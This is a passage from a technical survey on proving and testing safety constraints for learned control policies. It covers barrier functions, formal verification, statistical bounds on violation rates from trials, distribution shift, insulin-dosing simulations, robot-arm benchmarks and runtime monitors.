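For more complicated systems, finding h is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the framework that Qadri and colleagues use, computes the backward reachable tube by treating driving as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and a disturbance pushes towards it. For the braking vehicle, the worst disturbance is the lowest grip, and the edge of the tube is the curve d = v²/8. But the standard solvers put a grid over the state space, so they have the same problem with many dimensions.

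### Learning a barrier function from safe demonstrations

Demonstrations can help to find h. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the dynamics are known exactly and fit a function h that satisfies three conditions:

- h ≥ γ_safe at expert states well inside the region that the data cover
- h ≤ −γ_unsafe at sampled points in a thin layer around that region
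- ∇h(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state xᵢ, where uᵢ is the expert's action there

The γs are positive margins. The layer of points labelled unsafe keeps the certified region within the data, so the method does not need demonstrations of failure.

These conditions apply only at individual points, but the margins extend them to the states in between. Suppose the left side of the last condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region is within ε of an expert state. The left side can then fall by at most Lε between data points, so it stays at or above zero if

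ε ≤ γ_dyn / L

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a function can change. In the small example that Robey and colleagues checked in full, γ_dyn was 0.01 and ε was about 0.0167, so L could be at most 0.6.

Covering the region this densely requires on the order of (r/ε)ᵈ samples, where r is its width and d here is the number of state variables. With r = 1 and ε = 1/60, that is about 3,600 samples for two state variables and 47 billion for six. Robey and colleagues note that expert data reduce the number needed in practice, because the samples only need to cover the part of the state space that experts use.

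The fully checked example has two state variables. The true safe set contains every point where both coordinates are at most 1, but the demonstrations form a ring around the origin, and the certified region is a ring with radii from about 0.23 to 0.40. The centre of the ring is safe, but the method labels it unsafe because it contains no data. An extension avoids this by treating an enclosed area as safe if the system can't leave it without passing through the certified region. The check also seems to use the slope at each data point as the Lipschitz constant. The slope could be steeper nearby, so a strict proof would need a bound over the whole neighbourhood.

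Robey and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 64 neurons to keep two simulated aircraft at least 0.5 units apart. They trained it separately on data from an automatic controller with a hand-derived barrier function and on data from people steering the aircraft in a web-based simulator. Both learned functions kept the aircraft separated for every starting position tested. However, the system has six state variables, and its safety was tested only in simulation, without checking all the conditions.

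There is a further gap between this theorem and a cloned policy. The learned h is a control barrier function, which means that some safe action exists in every certified state. A clone might choose a different action. If a unit change in the action changes the rate of h by at most G, and the clone's action differs by at most e from the expert's action at the nearest data point, the proof extends to the clone when

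Lε + Ge ≤ γ_dyn

With γ_dyn = 0.01 and G = 1, e would have to be below 0.01 even with infinitely dense data. The inequality must hold everywhere in the region, so a bound on the clone's average error is not enough. Engineers can also use h to correct unsafe actions as they occur, which doesn't require an accurate clone.

Robey and colleagues recommend that the experts' demonstrations show how to move away from danger, because such actions satisfy the derivative condition by a larger margin.

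### Allowing for errors in the model and the camera

To cover a range of environments, the barrier condition needs to hold for every allowed version of the dynamics. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, subtract a term for each source of error. In simplified notation, their condition requires an action u for which

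∇h(x̂) · f̂(x̂, u) + α(h(x̂)) − ‖∇h(x̂)‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) − CΔ_X ≥ 0

Here f̂ is the model of the dynamics, Δ_F bounds its error when no action is applied, and Δ_G bounds the error in the effect of actions. x̂ is the state estimated from a camera image, Δ_X bounds the error in that estimate, and C limits how much that error can change the rest of the expression. For the braking vehicle, a model that predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² with an error of at most 2 m/s² would cover roads where the vehicle decelerates at 4 to 8 m/s². Larger error bounds cover more environments, but they also make it harder to find an h that satisfies the condition.

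Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A learned barrier function controlled the steering, and a built-in controller handled the speed. An automatic controller with full access to the car's state provided the demonstrations during a left turn. Lindemann and colleagues estimated both errors in the dynamics at 0.1. At each moment, the car used the smallest steering action that satisfied the inequality, so this was not a test of a cloned policy.

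With exact state information, the car performed much like the expert on most runs, but one run on an unfamiliar course ended in a collision. A valid proof would rule out a collision from any start in the certified region, so either that run started outside the region or at least one of the assumptions was false. In a second test, an 18-layer image network estimated the car's distance from its planned path, and the car's performance differed more from the expert's.

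These simulations are better evidence that the control method is useful than that the constraint provably holds. In the camera test, Lindemann and colleagues set Δ_X to 0.1 and chose the constants that make up C rather than calculating them from the learned function. They acknowledge that meeting every condition may not be possible in practice, and their algorithm stops when the conditions are "satisfactorily" met.

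The theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same image, and that the image is enough to recover the state. Rain on the lens or a change from day to night breaks the first assumption. The theorem could still hold if the image network's error stayed below Δ_X in all these conditions, but someone would have to establish that bound for each one.

### Proofs in logic carried over to a network

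Control engineers have already proved many simple strategies safe. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, transfers such a proof to a neural network. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion.

The proof starts from a control envelope, which specifies all the actions permitted in each state. In a cruise-control example, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits maximum braking, but it permits other accelerations only when the distance and relative speed satisfy certain conditions. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids a collision, however long the trip.

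The remaining step is to show that the network stays within the envelope. VerSAILLE reduces this to an open-loop check of whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of a region that the envelope never leaves. If it does, the safety proof applies to the network for runs of any length. Teuber and colleagues make this inference rigorous by representing the network as a program within the same logic.

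For the braking vehicle, the region would be d ≥ v²/8. The envelope would permit full braking at any time, but coasting for another 0.1 s only if d − 0.1v ≥ v²/8, so that the vehicle can still stop afterwards. The 7 m policy passes this check at every speed up to 7.09 m/s, the same limit as before. At 7.2 m/s it fails because it coasts when the line is 7.1 m away, while the envelope requires at least 7.2 m to coast. Because the method checks individual decisions instead of following whole runs, no errors build up over time.

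Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly handle conditions with terms such as v²/8. Teuber and colleagues also present an algorithm, Mosaic, that splits the problem into simpler ones that existing tools can solve and uses exact reasoning where an approximation is too coarse. Mosaic is complete for piecewise linear networks, so in principle it either proves the property or finds genuine counterexamples.

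On a standard benchmark in which aircraft climb or descend to avoid collisions, the method proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, it found the network unsafe and listed all the regions where the network chose a forbidden action. Engineers could use this list to retrain the network or design a fallback. Teuber and colleagues report that existing closed-loop tools could not guarantee safety for unlimited time because of approximation errors.

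The check does not depend on how the network was trained, so engineers could apply it to a cloned policy. But they first need a proven envelope for the environment. If the car ahead can brake suddenly, a proof that assumes constant speed does not apply, and the engineers need a new envelope and must check the network again.

### When another controller carries out the actions

Many policies do not control the machine directly. A drone's policy might request a tilt angle, and a faster controller then turns the drone to that angle. A proof based on a simple model may assume that the drone tilts instantly, which is false. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the resulting loss of safety:

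P(the full system stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here δ limits the chance of a violation in the simple model, and e₀ is the initial difference between the requested and actual angle. D limits the total change in the requests over the run, and β measures how much each change adds to the error. The factor α, which is less than 1, is the share of the error that remains after each step. L limits how much an error in the angle can change the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity. (Both α and L have different meanings here from those in the barrier conditions.)

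The proof adds up the possible differences between the simple and the full system at each step. The probability of any event, including a violation, differs between the two by at most this total. With δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.05, β = 0.2 and D = 1, the guaranteed probability of safety is 85% if α = 0.8. A slower controller with α = 0.95 lowers this to 47.5%. With α = 0.98 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

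Rabiei and colleagues tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated drone that had to reach a target without passing a vertical boundary. They varied the settings of the tilt controller and ran the drone from 100 starting positions for each combination. Violations occurred only where the controller was both slow and poorly damped, which was also where the tracking error was largest.

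This agrees with the direction of the theorem but does not test the number it gives. The theorem requires the expected total number of unsafe steps in the simple model to be at most δ. The training procedure instead limited a discounted average per step to 0.025, which could allow five or more unsafe steps in a 200-step run.

The proof does not require reinforcement learning, so the bound would also apply to a cloned policy with a known δ. But the bound covers only imperfect tracking, not every change in the environment. Suppose the braking policy requests 8 m/s² from a separate brake controller. On the wet road the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², so the error stays at 4 m/s² for as long as the vehicle is moving. The theorem assumes that the error shrinks when the request is constant, so it does not apply here.

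### What breaks a proof

A proof no longer applies when the dynamics leave the modelled range. At 7 m/s, the braking policy is proven safe for every deceleration of at least 4 m/s². It happens to remain safe down to 3.5 m/s², but on ice that allows only 1 m/s² the vehicle crosses the line at 5.9 m/s. If the range comes from measurements, the claim becomes probabilistic, as it did when friction varied from stop to stop. A runtime monitor can check whether the dynamics are still within the range.

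Camera input causes a different problem, because a reachability calculation requires the set of images the policy might receive in each state, and no equation describes this for a real street. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, such as a network that generates an image from the state. The surrogate adds error at every step of the calculation. A proof that uses it covers the generated images, and extends to real ones only if someone can bound the difference between the two. For example, training a surrogate on dry-weather images does not bound that difference in rain.

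A proof can be correct but verify the wrong constraint. Suppose a learner infers from demonstrations that the forbidden region begins half a metre beyond the line. With a ≥ 4 m/s² and no delay in braking, a verifier can correctly prove that the 7 m policy stays out of this region at speeds up to 7.7 m/s. At that speed on the wet road, the vehicle stops 0.4 m past the real line. The verifier would have to compare the inferred boundary with the real line to find the mistake, because the network and the dynamics are both correct.

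## Estimating the violation rate from trials and allowing for change

Testing does not require equations for the road or the camera, but it requires enough runs to put an upper bound on the true violation rate.

Suppose the braking vehicle makes 300 independent stops and never crosses the line. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. After n runs without a violation, the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is

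q̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q):

| Claimed limit on the violation rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

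The earlier claim about the vehicle, at most 1 violation in 1,000 stops with 99% confidence, therefore requires 4,603 stops without a violation. Completing the number of stops in the bottom right entry would take 32 days at one stop a minute, day and night.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general rule for bounding the violation rate when some runs violate the constraint. After k violations in n runs, the bound q̄ is the highest violation rate at which the probability of k or fewer violations is at least δ. One violation in 300 runs raises the 95% bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

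The rule limits how often an unsafe policy passes, but a safe policy can easily fail. A vehicle with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 stops without a violation. More runs would help if the engineer decides in advance how many violations to tolerate.

### Testing cloned policies in a new environment

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of bound to policies learned from demonstrations. They run the policy in the new environment and bound its success rate there, without assuming anything about how the environment has changed.

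In one experiment, a robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When another red object was in view, the robot succeeded in 4 of 50 runs. In another new scene, with no other red objects, it succeeded in 38 of 50. At 95% confidence, the true success rate was at least 3.5% in the first scene and 64.1% in the second. A user who needed a 60% success rate could accept the policy only for the second scene.

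These figures measure task success. The same arithmetic would work for violations if someone recorded them, but even 50 runs without a violation would leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the violation rate. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly use fewer than 50 runs.

They also tried small colour changes in five simulated tasks. A lime-green can on a beige floor made one policy much worse, and so did a tan square in another task, but a blue cube did little harm in a third. For each task they calculated 100 separate bounds, each from 40 runs. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%.

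Because there are so few runs, their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which gives a tighter bound than the standard one (Clopper–Pearson) at the same stated confidence. But after 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate can fall anywhere from zero to 0.99% depending only on the random number, and it is exactly zero one time in twenty. The standard bound is probably the better choice for safety claims that other people have to check.

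Both bounds require independent runs under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend writing down the number of runs, and the rule for choosing starting conditions, before the first run. Testing until the results look good breaks the assumption, and so does testing through a sunset that changes the light. (Sequential tests allow early stopping, but they need different bounds.)

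### Choosing a policy with the same trials

Engineers rarely test only one policy. Suppose they save 20 versions of the braking policy during training, give each one 300 trial stops and keep a version that had no violations. If every version has a true violation rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of finishing its trials without a violation, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The engineers would then report a bound just below 1% for a policy that is no better than the rest.

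Fixing a policy after each failed test and retesting it has the same effect. So does training on the trials, since training amounts to a search through an enormous number of policies.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager prove that if each of m bounds has confidence 1 − δ, the confidence in the lowest one can fall to (1 − δ)ᵐ. To restore it, each separate bound must use the smaller error probability

δ̄ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

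With 20 policies and δ = 5%, the allowed error probability for each policy is about 0.26%. Each policy then needs 594 runs without a violation to support an upper limit of 1% on its violation rate, or 11,880 runs in total. It usually takes fewer runs to choose a policy using whatever trials are available and then test only that policy on 299 new runs.

The algorithm in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses another part to calculate an upper bound on how badly the candidate breaks a constraint. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns no model.

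### Three ways to carry a bound to a changed environment

Running the policy in the deployment environment gives the most direct evidence of its violation rate, but this may be dangerous or impossible. The alternative is to bound the rate in the test environment and correct the bound for the change. Here P denotes probabilities in the test environment, P′ denotes probabilities in deployment, and V is the event that a run contains a violation.

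The simplest correction is to add the total variation distance d between the two environments. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event, so it follows immediately that

P′(V) ≤ P(V) + d

Small differences between the two environments add up over a run of T steps. Suppose that, in every state and for every action, their distributions of the next state differ by at most η. If one run in each environment shares as much randomness as possible with the other, the two runs diverge with probability at most η at each step. The probability that they diverge at some point is then at most Tη, so d is at most Tη. With η = 0.001 and 100 steps, d is at most 0.1, and a 1% bound on the violation rate becomes 11%.

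This method works well for rare faults. If the only change is that a sensor drops a reading with probability 0.001 per step, η is at most 0.001. The method is nearly useless for a small but constant change in the physics. If the road allows a braking deceleration of exactly 7.9 m/s² instead of exactly 8, every step of braking ends at a slightly different speed, so η = 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, even though the vehicle would still stop in time.

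Vincent, Feldman and Schwager avoid this waste by measuring only the change in outcomes. If the true violation rate is at most α above the simulated one, they correct the bound from q̄ to q̄ + α. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by varying the spread of its starting states, and the corrected bound held with its stated confidence whenever the violation rate rose by no more than α. But choosing α requires knowing how much the violation rate can rise, which is much of what the verification is meant to find out, and they acknowledge that the choice may be difficult.

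A second correction multiplies the bound instead. If no run is more than M times as likely in deployment as in testing, then

P′(V) ≤ M · P(V)

because every run that contains a violation gains at most a factor of M. Suppose 10% of the test stops were on wet road, but 30% of the stops in deployment will be. If nothing else differs, wet stops become three times as common and dry stops become rarer, so M = 3 and a bound of 1% becomes 3%. Adding the distance would give 21%, since the shares of wet and dry stops each change by 20 percentage points. To claim 1% in deployment, the engineer needs a test bound of one third of 1%, which takes 898 clean stops instead of 299.

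Multiplication works well when the change is in how often each condition occurs, but badly when the dynamics change at every step, because the ratios compound. A ratio of 1.01 per step grows to 2.7 over 100 steps, and a ratio of 1.1 grows to almost 14,000.

The third method reweights the individual trials. Each run i gets a weight wᵢ, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing, and the estimate is

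P′(V) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (1 if run i contains a violation, otherwise 0)

In the example, wet stops have a weight of 3 and dry stops a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Suppose 5 of 1,000 test stops end in a violation, a rate of 0.5%. The estimated rate in deployment is 1.5% if all five were on wet road and 0.39% if all five were on dry road. Multiplying the test rate by 3 would give 1.5% in both cases.

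This estimate is not a bound, but the engineer can get one by thinning the trials. Before looking at the outcomes, the engineer keeps every wet stop and keeps each dry stop with probability 0.78/3, or about 26%. On average 333 stops remain, and 30% of them are wet, so they behave like 333 stops in deployment. If none contains a violation, the usual formula gives a bound of 0.9%.

Reweighting needs overlap: every condition in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the tests. If all the test stops were on dry road, reweighting them can't show how the policy stops on wet road. Overlap also weakens over long runs when the dynamics change. If the average squared weight is 1.05 for a single step, and the steps behave alike, it is about 131 for 100 steps. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 trials then give about as much information as eight trials run under deployment conditions.

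| Correction | Bound or estimate | What someone must know | Who might know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the distance | q̄ + d | The largest difference in the probability of any event | A manufacturer with a measured fault rate |
| Multiply by the ratio | M · q̄ | A limit on how much more common any tested run becomes | An operator with weather or traffic records |
| Reweight the trials | Weighted average of outcomes | The ratio for every tested run | A test designer who set the mix, with an operator who counts conditions in service |

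None of these people can determine the quantity from the old trials. Weather records may show how often it rains in the new town, but not whether its wet roads are as slippery as the wet part of the test track. If the roads are more slippery, the weights are wrong even though the operator has counted the wet days correctly.

Giguere develops guarantees for several levels of such knowledge. In the easier cases, the shares of different groups change after deployment, and the user either knows the new shares exactly or can bound them. A harder case allows more general changes. Suppose the vehicle makes 900 dry and 100 wet test stops without a violation. Upper bounds of 0.41% on the dry-road violation rate and 3.6% on the wet-road rate then hold jointly with 95% confidence. If the user knows that 30% of stops in deployment will be wet, the overall bound is 1.4%. If the user knows only that the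 share will be between 10% and 40%, the bound is 1.7%.

Giguere's experiments tested fairness constraints on classifiers that used student data, so they are not evidence about robots. When the mix of students changed after deployment, earlier algorithms of the same type stopped meeting their safety guarantee, while the new ones still met theirs. The new algorithms generally needed more data and were less accurate.

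### Constraints lost on unseen patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how well policies kept a constraint when the dynamics changed. The policies learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, not from demonstrations, but the study is useful here because it recorded safety as well as task performance.

The task was to manage blood glucose in simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy could recommend a dose of insulin or a meal. The simulator covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. Patients differed in how strongly they responded to insulin and how fast they absorbed it, but the policy could not observe these traits.

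Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms that limit the accumulated cost of unsafe states. They trained each policy on a single patient in one-day runs, then tested it over seven days on that patient and nine others in the same group. They used two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index combines the dangers of low and high glucose, where lower is better. Their example safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

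| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
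| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. PCPO, the eighth, improved slightly, but this means little because it had already failed in training.

The clinical measures differ from the cost that the algorithms limited during training, although Kwon and colleagues found the two were correlated. The table therefore shows a loss of clinical safety but does not directly show how far the policies exceeded their cost limit. The requirements are also averages, so a policy could meet them and still let one patient's glucose fall dangerously low.

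More days of testing on the training patient could not have revealed the problem. For a claim about patients in general, each patient counts as one trial, however many days of data they provide. Even if all nine unseen patients in a group had met the requirements, up to 28% of similar patients might still fail to meet them, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 patients without a failure.

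Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that checks the policy's recommendations without retraining it. A separate network learns several typical patterns of glucose change and combines them to match each patient's recent data. It predicts the next two hours for the policy's most likely insulin doses, each paired with every available meal size. The filter makes an action less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold. If actual glucose is below 60, the filter makes a rescue meal more likely and insulin less likely. Between 60 and 80, it doesn't intervene, because noisy predictions had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

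For comparison, they tested a filter with fixed rules similar to those in some insulin pumps. The table shows how many of the eight algorithms met both requirements on unseen patients, averaged over patients and three training runs.

| Diabetes type | No filter | Fixed rules | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Type 2 with pump | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Type 2 without pump | 2 | 0 | 4 |

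The predictive filter raised the number of successful combinations from 5 to 15 out of 24. The largest gains were for type 2 patients with a pump, where CPO's time in range rose from 82% to 95% and PPO-Lag's from 80% to 94%. But the filter could do little for PCPO, because it mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours. For patients without a pump, the filter made glucose levels more variable with three of the algorithms.

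Which filter looks safer depends on the constraint. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, the reported frequency of low-glucose events was 12.4% without a filter, 5.5% with the predictive filter and 1.8% with fixed rules. The fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the predictive filter for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, but they did worse overall because they caused too much high glucose, which rose from 0.3% to 7.1% for CPO. If the constraint were only that glucose must never fall below 70, the fixed rules would have been the better choice for these patients.

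Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the predictive filter. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction never exceeds the true glucose level by more than ε over the next two hours. If the filter then permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε, the true level stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold of 80 allows for an error of 10 mg/dL. On unseen patients, however, the average prediction error was above 10 in five of the nine groups, and it reached 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. The theorem's assumption is therefore doubtful where the patients differ most from the training data. The filter also only discourages flagged actions, so the policy may still choose them.

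The improvement in the simulator is better supported than the guarantee, but the main tests assumed that patients followed every accepted recommendation. Results generally worsened when patients followed only three quarters or half of these recommendations. Kwon and colleagues add that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the predictions.

### Stress tests of policies trained on demonstrations

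Most evidence on how policies trained on demonstrations perform in changed environments comes from robot arms, and most of it consists of task failure counts. Many of these tests use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven such models on simulated tasks. They succeeded in 79% to 97% of ordinary runs, but only 40% to 63% of runs with some disturbance. They kept on average a third of their usual success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view, 48% when their actions took effect late, and 78% when there were distracting objects. The ordinary tests were also a poor guide to which model was more robust. One model scored 95% in them and 50% under disturbance, while another scored 94% and 58%.

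The kind of change matters as much in tests on *LIBERO-Plus*. The success rate of a model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, by 21 when the objects moved, and by 79, to 9.8%, when the camera moved. Results listed in *MambaAct* (2026) show a different weakness in OpenVLA-OFT, another model of this type. It succeeded in 89% of runs with altered lighting, 56% with a moved camera, and 32% when the arm started in a new position.

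None of these figures is a violation rate. A robot that freezes in an unfamiliar scene fails its task but may harm nothing, and a robot can knock over a glass on the way to its target and still be counted as successful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows how much task failure and violation rates can differ even when the environment does not change. It replays existing tests and checks each run against temporal-logic rules, such as those against excessive contact and disturbing other objects. Among 15 policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, between 18% and 28% of runs were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule.

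*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports unsafe successes and unsafe failures separately. Across four models, 6% to 12% of runs succeeded unsafely and 15% to 37% failed unsafely. Unsafe failures were more common for every model, but checking only the failed runs would have missed the unsafe successes.

A simulator's rules can also hide violations. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) studied agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Many tests of such agents let them slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so the collision barely hinders them. Under this rule, adding a guard against collisions left the success rate unchanged but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4 to 12 percentage points. When a collision stopped the agent from moving forward, the same guard raised the success rate by 7 to 29 points.

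*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a constraint holds in a changed environment, because it varies the scene and scores safety separately from success. After large layout changes, the models still completed many tasks but followed the safety constraints less well. More demonstrations per task improved both scores, although a motion planner with privileged information about the scene still did better. A stable success rate after a change is therefore weak evidence that the constraint still holds.

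### Choosing the test environments

The binomial bound applies to the process that generated the runs, so what engineers can claim depends on how they choose test environments. They can draw environments at random, search for the worst one, or work through a grid of declared conditions.

Random draws support a claim about the average environment if they match deployment and each run has its own fresh draw. In the fleet example, one of the 100 crossings has smooth paving where every vehicle overshoots the line. If engineers make 300 stops and choose a crossing at random for each, they have a 95% chance of including the smooth one. If they instead choose 10 crossings at random and make 30 stops at each, the chance is only 10%. The rule of three is valid only for the first plan, because it uses a fresh draw for every stop.

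A search for the worst case uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose an engineer tests the braking policy at an approach speed of 10 m/s. The vehicle crosses the line on roads that give 6 and 7 m/s² of braking, but stops in time at 7.5. It also stops in time at 7.25, but crosses at 7.125. These five tests show that the policy needs somewhere between 7.125 and 7.25 m/s², which a few hundred random tests on good roads might never reveal. For a more complex task, a program can search for the smallest safety margin, such as the temporal-logic margin introduced earlier.

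A violation found this way is a counterexample if the environment is realistic. But a search that finds nothing gives no bound on the violation rate, because the program didn't choose its runs at random and may have missed violations. Engineers also can't add the violations from a search to a random sample, because the search was designed to find them.

A grid shows which declared conditions have been tested, but seven factors at five levels each produce 78,125 combinations. Changing one factor at a time, as *LIBERO-Plus* does in its main tests, would leave 29 conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1% in every one of them, engineers would need 299 clean runs in each, or 8,671 in total. They would not need a correction like the one for the 20 policies, because the claim requires all 29 conditions to have clean records, and any condition with a violation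 rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of producing 299 clean runs. These runs still would not test rain and a moved camera together. *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes 19 separate changes and one test that applies all of them at once. The combined test can expose interactions between changes, but a failure in it does not identify the cause.

Knowledge of the physics can make a grid much smaller. For the braking vehicle, less grip and higher speed always make stopping harder, so a test at the lowest declared grip and the highest declared speed covers every easier combination. Test conditions for a camera-based policy can't be ranked this way. For example, nobody could have known whether a lime-green can or a blue cube would be harder for the robot to pick up before it tried.

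## Monitoring a run for a coming violation

Tests before deployment can miss conditions that nobody thought to include, so engineers also monitor the policy while it runs. A runtime monitor calculates a score from whatever it can measure and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm usually triggers a fallback such as a controlled stop.

### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | What it needs | What it can miss |
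|---|---|---|
| The constraint, now or a moment ahead | A measurement of the constrained quantity and a way to predict it | Violations that develop faster than the prediction, or under new dynamics |
| The assumptions of a proof | A verified model and sensors for its variables | Anything the model leaves out |
| The novelty of the observations | Recordings of normal runs | Failures in situations that look familiar |
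| The policy's own inconsistency | Access to the actions the policy plans | Mistakes that the policy makes consistently |
| A learned forecast of failure | Examples of failure, real or simulated | Kinds of failure that the examples lack |

The most direct option is to monitor the constraint itself, here the vehicle's remaining distance to the line. The monitor has to raise the alarm when that distance falls to the stopping distance, because an alarm at the line can't prevent the violation. Stopping distance is longer on the wet road, so a threshold calculated for the dry road triggers the alarm too late.

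The other choices also work poorly for the 7 m policy on the wet road. A novelty monitor that receives only speed and distance detects nothing unusual until the vehicle brakes. Halfway from the braking point to the line, the vehicle is still doing 8.5 m/s, whereas the dry-road runs had slowed to 6.6 m/s by then. The novelty score would rise, but too late, because the vehicle cannot stop in time once it is less than 12.5 m from the line. A monitor of the policy's consistency may never raise an alarm, because the policy keeps planning full braking until the vehicle has crossed the line. To forecast the violation, a monitor would need some sign of the wet road before the braking point, such as a camera image or a rain sensor reading.

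### Checking whether a proof still applies

The safety proof for the braking vehicle depends on the assumption that full braking gives at least 4 m/s². ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, turns such assumptions into a runtime check. It starts from a model with a safety proof in differential dynamic logic, which VerSAILLE also uses. It then derives a formula that compares successive measurements, and proves that the model allows any change that satisfies the formula. As long as the measured motion fits the model, the safety proof still applies to the real vehicle.

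For the braking vehicle, the formula would require the speed to fall by at least 0.4 m/s in every 0.1 s of full braking. Suppose the vehicle starts braking at 7 m/s, 7 m from the line, on ice that limits its deceleration to 1 m/s². After 0.1 s the speed has dropped by only 0.1 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the vehicle is 6.3 m from the line and would need to decelerate at about 3.8 m/s² to stop in time.

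The monitor has correctly detected that the proof no longer applies, but too late for the brakes to help. Stopping from 7 m/s on that ice takes 24.5 m, so a short, light brake test 40 m before the line would reveal the problem while there is still room to stop, if the ice is already there.

Mitsch and Platzer also describe monitors that check each control decision, and monitors that allow for bounded deviations from the model over the next step. Neither kind can predict an unbounded change, such as a patch of ice that begins one metre ahead.

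Sensor noise makes the check less precise. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, a deceleration calculated over 0.1 s can be wrong by 1 m/s². To be sure that the true value is at least 4 m/s², the monitor has to measure at least 5 m/s², so it will raise alarms on some roads that the proof covers. Measuring over half a second reduces the error to 0.2 m/s², but the vehicle travels about 3 m in that time.

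A correct alarm doesn't mean that a violation is coming. At 7 m/s, for example, the policy still stops in time on a road that allows 3.7 m/s² of braking. More seriously, the monitor can't detect when a proof is about the wrong line, because the motion still fits the model.

### Setting an alarm threshold

The remaining kinds of monitor produce a score, such as novelty, that has no natural threshold. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

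Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The threshold is then the 95th smallest of those 99 scores. The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new run's highest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

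For N calibration runs and an error rate ε, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, give the general rule. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

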